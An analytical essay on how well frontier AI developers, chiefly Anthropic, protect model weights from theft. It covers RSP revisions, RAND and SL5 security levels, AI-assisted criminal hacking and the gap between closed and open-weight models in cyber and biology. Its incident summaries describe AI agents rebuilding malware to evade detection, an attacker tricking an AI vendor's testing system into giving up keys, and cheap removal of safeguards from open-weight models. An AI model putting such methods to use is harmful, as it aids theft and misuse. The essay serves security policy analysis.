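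Anthropic was much less confident nine months later, when it announced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. It said it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, but that the stronger protections in the old policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It also said it had recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 wording, unless by "achievable" Anthropic meant achievable with help from other companies and governments.

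Some of the doubt predated the announcement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, began pushing for it in February 2025, a month before Anthropic added the higher biological threshold to its policy. He has said that when he first promoted such policies, he already thought companies could not secure weights against states if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting companies to start working towards it and adjust later.

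In May 2025, Anthropic excluded insiders with access to the weights, saying that the risk didn't warrant protection against them. But Karnofsky recalls that some people at Anthropic thought ASL-3 was supposed to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, a goal he considers unrealistic for the time the company had. Both reasons may have played a part. His remark is some evidence that feasibility influenced borderline decisions about what the standard covered, but it concerns insiders, and Anthropic had excluded targeted state hacking seven months earlier.

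### SL4 and SL5 are different problems

Anthropic's announcement illustrated how hard the higher levels would be by quoting RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But Anthropic recommends only roughly SL4, the level aimed at ordinary state operations, for the higher biological threshold. The quotation therefore shows that SL5, a harder level than Anthropic recommends, was out of reach in 2024.

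RAND's judgement also depended on how people use the models. In a passage SecurityWeek quoted, RAND said it was not feasible to protect models "interacting with the internet" against the most capable attackers. A developer could keep a model on an isolated network and let only a few people use it, as governments do with some secrets, but it would then have very little to sell. For a company like Anthropic, "impossible" partly means impossible while running a large public service and keeping up with competitors.

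Some of the evidence on feasibility came from people at the companies that would have to pay for stronger security. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies, and RAND thanked Karnofsky and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, for their contributions. Company staff know their own systems best, but they also have a reason to see strong security as impractical. Six of the other experts worked on information security for governments, which gives some balance.

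#### Time and hardware

Later work mostly agrees that SL5 would take years. In 2025 IFP, an American think tank, proposed a rapid push towards it and estimated that the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. Sella Nevo, who wrote the proposal, also co-wrote RAND's report, so the estimate isn't fully independent.

The main group working to make SL5 possible is the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit of engineers and security specialists. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, said the group aimed to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. The group has since given its target as 2028 or 2029.

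In May 2026 the group published the first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). This version concentrates on work that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing skills. A company that decides it needs SL5 only when its model crosses a threshold would therefore be several years late.

Some of the hardware may not be ready either. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists problems including whether manufacturers will produce AI chips that meet the requirements in time and how to train one model across several sites. If nobody can secure the network links between sites, staff would have to move large amounts of data on physical storage devices, which could rule out this kind of training.

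Less demanding levels also need work. Two years after RAND defined the five levels, specialists were still developing a detailed standard for SL3, the middle level, which is aimed at criminal gangs and insiders. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on the SL5 standard.

#### Money and lost speed

Most public discussion of the burden of stronger security is about slower work rather than money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define security levels for AI know-how, and for the top two they list isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, separate supply chains, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. These levels apply to ideas rather than weights, but many of the same people handle both.

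A company might fear the delay such measures could cause more than the bill for guards and equipment. If the measures slowed research by 20 percent, after a year the company would be about two and a half months behind where it would otherwise have been. Anthropic released several new models in roughly that much time in the autumn of 2026.

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Most standard state operations | Most top-priority state operations |
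| Position so far | Anthropic said in August 2026 that no leading developer could stop states that use new zero-day chains | RAND judged it impossible in 2024 |
| Time | Probably years for some measures | The SL5 Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029 |
| Hardware | Devices that limit how fast data can leave | Specially secured AI chips, which may not arrive in time |
| Government help | Perhaps for some measures | Probably essential |

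#### Two kinds of help

Anthropic's phrase "collective action" covers two obstacles. The first is competition, because a company that accepts slower research falls behind rivals that don't. A rule binding all of them would largely solve this. The second is that a company lacks some things only a government can readily supply, such as intelligence about who is planning an attack, and an industry-wide rule wouldn't provide them.

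Competition is probably the larger obstacle to SL4, while the obstacles to SL5 include both competition and the limits of what a company can do alone. The SL5 Task Force says that some of its requirements imitate government security where private methods may not be good enough, and that governments may eventually have to step in. According to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's host plans to propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA, which funds advanced technology for the US military.

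In a separate report, RAND describes four ways to get companies to improve their security. A government could enforce standards on developers of high-risk models, or let its own agencies use products only from developers it has approved. An industry body could certify companies. Or companies could keep regulating themselves while the government shared more intelligence and expertise. Only enforced standards would reliably bind a competitor that didn't want to take part, so the other three would do less to ease companies' fear of falling behind.

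### Did Anthropic ever ask for more than it could do?

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised protection against states for AI research capabilities. If feasibility alone had set the line, Anthropic would have avoided promising this for any capability. The threshold was a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which Anthropic defined as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. It estimated that effective compute normally rises 35-fold a year, so two years' worth would be about a thousandfold rise.

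Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security for a model at that level of AI research ability, and thought an even higher standard might be necessary. This was firmer than its wording for biology, where it said only that it "expected" the higher threshold to require ASL-4. Keeping a state away from a model's weights is equally hard whether the model is good at biology or at AI research, so Anthropic seems to have based the difference on what a thief could do with the model.

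Karnofsky supports this reading. He has said that Anthropic based its targets for the later thresholds on what would keep risk low, without asking whether they were achievable, and he now thinks this was a mistake.

The test is weaker than it looks, though, because a company can make a promise about a distant capability without having to do much yet. In May 2025 Anthropic was about to need ASL-3 security for Claude Opus 4, and it set the same standard for the nearer of its two AI research thresholds. It required protection against states at the two more distant thresholds, one for biology and one for AI research. A company guided by risk might set its thresholds this way, but so might one that wanted to delay the harder security work.

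#### The recommendations for the whole industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides a better test because it lists what the company itself plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should do in separate columns. The recommendations for all developers assume that everyone acts together, so they shouldn't be limited by what one company can achieve alone.

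| Capability | Requirement in May 2025 | Recommendation to the industry since February 2026 | Anthropic's own plan since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower biological threshold | ASL-3 security, against non-state attackers | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Higher biological threshold | ASL-4 security expected, against states | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
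| Great acceleration of AI research | ASL-4 security at minimum | Roughly SL4, and no significant help even to teams backed by leading states | Research into extreme security, and close monitoring of its own AI development |

At the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends less than it already does. Its example of a suitable precaution is central control over outside software and updates, which is far from what SL4 involves. If Anthropic thought states were a serious danger at this level but too hard to stop, the industry column would have been a natural place to admit it, as it did for the higher threshold. Its modest recommendation there is therefore the best evidence that risk explains the lower line.

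This isn't conclusive, because Anthropic wrote both columns. Its models were already at or near the lower threshold in February, so if it had recommended SL4 there, it would have fallen short of its own recommendation from the first day. Recommending SL4 at the higher threshold avoided this problem, since Anthropic judged that none of its models had crossed it. However, Anthropic also promised that its Risk Reports would address any gaps between its security and its recommendations, which suggests it was prepared for some embarrassment.

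Anthropic's recommendations for AI research also suggest that feasibility played a part. Anthropic wants developers to show that theft wouldn't significantly help even a team backed by a "top-tier" state. A leading state would probably treat the weights of such a model as one of its most important targets, and RAND designed SL5 to defend against attacks of that priority. But Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, although in 2025 it thought something above ASL-4 might be necessary.

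An agreement between governments could lower the recommended level further. Anthropic says the right security depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible system for enforcing the recommendations. If several governments joined such a system, developers would no longer have to treat them as threats to one another's weights. This assumes that governments would keep their word not to steal weights, which would be difficult to check.

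In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic kept the same security recommendations.

### What Anthropic stopped promising in version 3.0

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If one of its models had crossed the higher biological threshold, it would have had to either stop or meet the required standard, which it expected to be ASL-4.

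A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the total danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

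In version 3.0, protection against states at the higher threshold became a recommendation. Anthropic's own plan for a model that crosses that threshold is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. The wider coverage seems to mean mostly that Anthropic's filters would block more kinds of request. The plan adds no specific defence against theft, so a model that could stand in for a leading weapons specialist might have the same weight security as one that could help only a novice.

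Anthropic's security could still rise again, because it has promised to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. In version 3.1 it also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI say Anthropic changed its starting point. It used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would produce the same result if every company cooperated, but they differ when no company moves first, because the old rule would have pushed Anthropic to act or to announce publicly that it was using the footnote.

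### Karnofsky's defence

Early in 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher biological threshold or the AI research threshold within two years. Karnofsky's main argument is that there was no plausible way to protect the weights against state attackers in that time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or offering the models only in very limited settings.

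He doesn't think Anthropic should do either alone. He thinks some companies close behind it would treat its pause as an opportunity, so the most careful developer would lose influence without making the world safer. He also expects a long period in which tests can neither show that a model is safe nor convince outsiders that it is dangerous. A company that stopped then might look alarmist.

Karnofsky's other argument is about honesty in testing. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed the higher threshold could have halted much of the company's work, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below it or that the safeguards would be ready. He doesn't believe the pressure led anyone to make an unreasonable judgement, but he wanted to remove it.

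This second argument is more persuasive, because the incentive is obvious and would affect even careful people. It also makes Anthropic's later judgements slightly more credible, because the company has kept placing its models below the higher threshold since February 2026, even though crossing it would now have much milder consequences for the company. Some pressure to stay below the threshold remains, since people would ask why a model over it didn't have the SL4 security that Anthropic recommends.

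The argument about time is harder to assess. It depends on the premise that Anthropic must stay near the front of the field, which critics dispute. It also leaves open whether the company could have started earlier. RAND urged developers in 2024 to begin investing immediately. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, allows three to four years to reach SL5, so a similar effort begun in mid-2024 might have succeeded between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Anthropic now thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Starting in mid-2024 would probably have been too late to reach SL5 by then, but it might have been early enough for SL4.

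Karnofsky has also questioned whether the weights deserve so much of a company's attention. He considers the limits on outgoing traffic reasonable, but worries that they drew effort away from dull improvements that protect against many threats. He prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable, and gives the example of a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal best than when trying to beat the world record.

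### What Williams and Freund made of the change

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They thought this made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a strong public signal of danger, and they don't expect the same effect from a report that admits high risk while defending a release.

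They viewed the policy more favorably after studying it closely. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they accept that competition is a problem. They think the company could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

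They also point out that Anthropic hasn't weakened any existing protection, and that it has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. For weight security, this promise will have little effect until a competitor has better security, but it could matter a great deal if one company reached SL4.

Their criticisms are mostly about what Anthropic could still do:

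- It could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability.
- If only strong regulation can solve the problem, as its own argument implies, it should campaign harder for it.
- It sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out in public reports.
- Other companies may follow its example by weakening their promises without publishing more in return.

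*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critical essay on the rewrite, objects that Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. The same objection applies to weight security. Anthropic writes that a strong argument at the higher threshold "would likely mean" roughly SL4, so a developer could claim that something less was enough.

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic now estimates both the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate makes it harder to excuse weak security by pointing to competitors. But it doesn't make the weights harder to steal, and their security now depends largely on a separate list of goals.

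### How far the security goals have got

That list is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic first published with version 3.0. The goals have dates but are not binding. Anthropic says it will try to avoid making them less ambitious just because it fails to carry them out. These were the main security goals as of 19 October 2026:

| Goal | Target date | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" projects on extreme security | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
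| Build a small trial version of Anthropic's research systems under extreme security | First stage by 15 May, later moved to 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved, but with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced a model's output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Record all critical AI development in one place and have AI search the records for threats | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
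| Complete a strong majority of a long list of ordinary security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with data-centre and platform security added in October |

The trial of extreme security is the most relevant to state attackers because it tests how much isolated networks would slow people's work. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier versions, shows that the company postponed the first stage in May to speed up the ordinary improvements. The company said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

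By October it was more hopeful. It had built trial environments, listed the controls it would need and begun to put them into use. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". This plan covers models answering questions, which may be easier to isolate than research, where hundreds of people constantly need to make changes. The public Roadmap doesn't include the productivity loss measured in the trials, although that figure would show better than anything else in it whether SL4 is practical.

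The output-checking project would help Anthropic notice if an attacker had secretly altered or replaced a model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying the weights. Anthropic now signs all of its internal model traffic with this system, which has caught one harmless fault.

Several of the projects Anthropic considered but didn't choose in April would have dealt more directly with theft. One would have let staff use models only through a controlled interface, without handling the raw weights. Another would have tested continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs, which might help against employees a state had recruited. Anthropic may still be doing some of this work, since the Roadmap lists only its priorities and the public version leaves out some details.

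The most worrying part is that Anthropic's security may not be ready in time. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends roughly SL4 for that capability. But it doesn't expect to finish the ordinary security improvements until July 2027, and it hasn't said they would bring it up to SL4.

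## How do AI-assisted hacking and open-weight models change the case?

The security a model needs can change even if the evidence about its biological ability stays the same. AI is making criminals better hackers, which raises the security that every guarded model needs. Keeping criminals away from the weights may now take controls that developers used to associate with defending against states. Open-weight models are also improving, which reduces the value of guarding older models, because a thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally useful one is free to download.

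### Criminals who can work like a state operation

When Anthropic set the scope of ASL-3, it assumed that only about ten non-state groups had the resources to build new attack chains from unknown flaws. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic wrote that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. It now sees intent, more than sophistication, as the main difference between state hackers and criminals.

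One of its state cases concerns a Russian-speaking operator whom public reporting links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard. The operator used AI at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and stole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body. When security products began detecting the operator's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it evaded them.

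The main criminal case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software provider. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. Model weights are also terabytes in size, so criminals can already move data on roughly that scale when nothing slows them down.

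Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and there is no sign that the victims had defences like those around Claude's weights. The attackers mostly relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment. Anthropic said none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique.

But Anthropic's scope clause is about new flaws, and a hacker can find a new flaw with an old technique. A Chinese-speaking espionage group, two of whose members were undergraduates, used AI agents to search network equipment for flaws around the clock. One search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A lone French-speaking hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, to break into at least four sites. Breaking into a website is far easier than building a chain of exploits that reaches guarded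 weights, but "about ten" now looks like a low estimate of how many groups could try.

Some criminals are also interested in AI models themselves. A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to access an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic said the attacker tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. The attacker wanted to use the model rather than copy its weights, but a stolen copy would have served the same purpose.

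### How good is Claude Mythos Preview at hacking?

The hackers in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with the stronger Mythos models, to which it had restricted access. Criminals will probably get comparable models eventually, so Mythos Preview gives some idea of what a developer should prepare for.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills. One is exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The research group combined about fifteen tests, mostly of this skill, and found Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

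The improvement was less clear in the other skill, finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so they may have found more because they searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

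Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two of the companies that tried the model, reported that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Anthropic had treated a similar skill as rare.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while no other model completed it. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. That question matters most here because the computers that hold Claude's weights should be well defended.

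### Which controls would better criminals make necessary?

RAND's attacker classes give a rough idea of how much labour AI would have to replace. A standard state operation has 100 people for a year. A crime syndicate has ten people for several months, or about five person-years if "several" means six. AI that let each criminal do the work of twenty people would close the gap in labour, but it wouldn't give the syndicate a state's legal cover, its power to tap telephone lines or its skill at planting agents inside the target company.

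A developer worried about AI-assisted gangs would therefore need only part of SL4. The most relevant measures defend against software attacks, such as isolating the stored weights. Measures against wiretaps and planted employees would matter less. That is less work than implementing all of SL4, although some of the defenses against software attacks could take years to build.

Better hacking tools can increase biological risk even if the model's knowledge of biology stays the same. In the earlier example comparing thieves, ASL-3 cut the chance of theft by non-state groups from 5 percent to 1 percent. If better hacking tools raised it back to 5 percent, the biological risk from those groups would be five times as high.

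The wording of a company's security commitment determines whether it requires stronger controls as attackers improve. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against criminal groups, so it would have needed better controls as those groups became more capable. A gang that used AI to build new attack chains would probably still have been in scope, because it would lack a state's resources. A fixed list of controls, like the one OpenAI publishes, doesn't become stricter when attackers improve. Anthropic now plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it could arguably do by leaving the same controls in place even if they stopped fewer attackers.

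### Defenders have the same tools

A developer can use AI to find its own security weaknesses before anyone else does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies for this purpose through Project Glasswing. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as an elite security researcher. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including Mythos Preview, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

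Fixing a flaw also stops every attacker from using it, including states. If flaws in well-checked software start to run out, as the curl result suggests they might, zero-day attacks could become harder even for intelligence agencies. A company that builds the strongest models can also use them to find and fix flaws in its own systems months before criminals have anything similar.

This advantage has limits. A fix helps only once every affected machine has it, and Epoch AI expects that wide access to models like Mythos would force companies to install fixes much faster. Anthropic also relies on outside software and cloud systems that it can't repair itself. Better code does little to stop an attacker who has a valid password. Anthropic also expects attackers to improve faster than defences.

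The extortionist who wanted the unreleased Claude model had first tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its access keys for several companies' models. Anthropic said the attacker never compromised its own systems. The keys let the attacker use those models but not copy their weights, so the case is weak evidence about weight theft, but it shows that a weakness at one company can let unauthorized people use another company's models.

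The defenders' head start may also be short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models could hack about as well as the best closed models (those whose weights stay private) released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, but Barry's figures place it closer to the best closed models from before Mythos Preview.

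Anthropic can ban a gang that uses Claude, as it did in all these cases, but nobody can ban a gang that runs its own copy of an open-weight model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests of building exploits.

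### How far behind are open-weight models in biology?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the gap in biology alone. Most 2026 estimates cover general ability:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, put the best closed models less than a year ahead.
- CAISI found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.
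- *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science newsletter, cited an Epoch AI estimate of about four months.

CAISI also gave the models two tests that mix physics, chemistry and biology. On the first, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview 92.9 percent, but the gap may be small only because the test has become too easy to separate strong models. On the second, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and Mythos Preview 83.0 percent. Neither test covers the practical laboratory advice that would matter most to a novice.

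A more relevant comparison is between gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, and o3, one of its best closed models. On a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points lower than o3, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Release dates allow a rougher inference. If GLM-5.2 matches a closed model from December 2025, it is probably more capable overall than Claude Opus 4, the first ASL-3 model, which was released in May 2025. It is probably also more capable than most of the models that novices used in the large laboratory trial that summer. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so if its biology skills have kept pace with its other abilities, stealing Opus 4 today would add almost nothing to the danger.

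Developers of open-weight models can also catch up through distillation, which doesn't require a closed model's weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

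A six-month lag matters more when the best models are improving quickly. SecureBio found that leading models were becoming more useful across the whole range of work that someone might misuse, including laboratory troubleshooting. But its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on OpenAI's newest flagship, described mixed changes and no distinct jump in biology. If the best models keep improving this unevenly, open-weight models could close much of the gap while still several months behind.

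### Do safeguards on open-weight models last?

Open-weight models are usually less cautious than closed ones to begin with. Of the 52 models covered in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious refused almost every dangerous biology question, and no open-weight model came close to that rate. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

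These differences would not stop a determined user for long, because further training removes refusals from an open-weight model as it does from a stolen one. Judging what theft adds therefore requires comparing what a capable user could get out of each model after modifying it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging open-weight models by this worst case, and by that standard less capable models count as dangerous to release.

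*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, trained a copy of it to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats. The copy still fell short of o3, which was itself below OpenAI's High threshold for biology. That was reassuring in 2025, but open-weight models have improved much since then.

A more durable approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that this filtering greatly reduced a language model's knowledge of topics used as stand-ins for biological threats, with little effect on its general knowledge. The filtering also withstood later retraining much better than other safeguards did.

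But even if filtering the training data works much better, it still doesn't work very well. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering of a fairly small language model for less than $100. Their experiments used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting things about viruses and hardly affected their other work. The effect was greater in larger models. Further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost no more than about $80 for the largest model.

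Leading open-weight models are far bigger, so restoring what filtering removed from them would probably cost more. It would also take the missing data and some skill in training models. Filtering should therefore work better against novices than against governments, which can supply their own experts and data. At the lower biological threshold, where novices are the main concern, filtering could help keep downloadable models less dangerous than those that would have to be stolen.

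Filtering could also make theft from closed developers less dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues point to a related technique that confines risky knowledge to a small part of a model, which the developer can then remove to make a second version. Only trusted users would need the complete version, so the developer could keep fewer copies of it and concentrate its strongest security on them. No leading company has said that it protects its weights this way.

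However, open-weight developers may not adopt such measures widely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for these models.

### When theft still adds something

A stolen model is more useful than a free one only until open-weight models catch up. Someone who gets the copy late may gain nothing from it. The table shows how many months of advantage would remain, assuming that open-weight models trail closed ones by a constant interval:

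| When the user gets the stolen copy | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month after the model's release | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 months after release | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 months after release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This makes limits on outgoing traffic more valuable. In the earlier example, a thief who copied two terabytes slowly enough to avoid attention needed more than seven months. If open-weight models lag by seven months or less, the thief could download an equivalent model before finishing the theft.

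Open-weight models also weaken the main reason for worrying about state thieves at the lower threshold, which was that their copies might leak to terrorists. A government might keep a stolen model for a year or more before losing control of it, and by then terrorists could probably download one as good. A leak would still be dangerous if it happened within weeks, or if the government had stolen an unreleased model well ahead of anything public.

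Better hacking and better open-weight models could cancel each other out in their effect on the risk from theft. Suppose AI raises the chance of a non-state theft from 1 to 5 percent. Suppose also that a stolen model once added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack, but an open-weight model now provides 0.08 of those points. Theft then adds only 0.02 points, so the overall risk from theft stays at 0.001 percent. The world is still more dangerous than before, because anyone can get most of the model's help without stealing it.

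Each developer could misuse this reasoning by pointing to the models already available and concluding that its own weak security or open release adds very little risk. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Anthropic's 2023 baseline avoids part of this problem at the higher threshold, but that baseline is for judging whether a model is dangerous. To judge how much risk a theft would add, Anthropic has to consider what the thief could download today.

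The case for weight security stays strong when a closed model can do something important that no open-weight model can. The clearest example would be the first model to cross the higher biological threshold. Even a short lead would matter, because a state with a weak weapons programme could gain the specialist expertise it lacked by stealing that model. A few months before open-weight models caught up would also give governments time to improve their defences and decide whether anyone should release such a model openly.

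Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. If a company published one that had crossed the higher threshold, guarding other models of the same ability would do little to prevent biological attacks. If no company did, the lead would last as long as the security around the closed models held.
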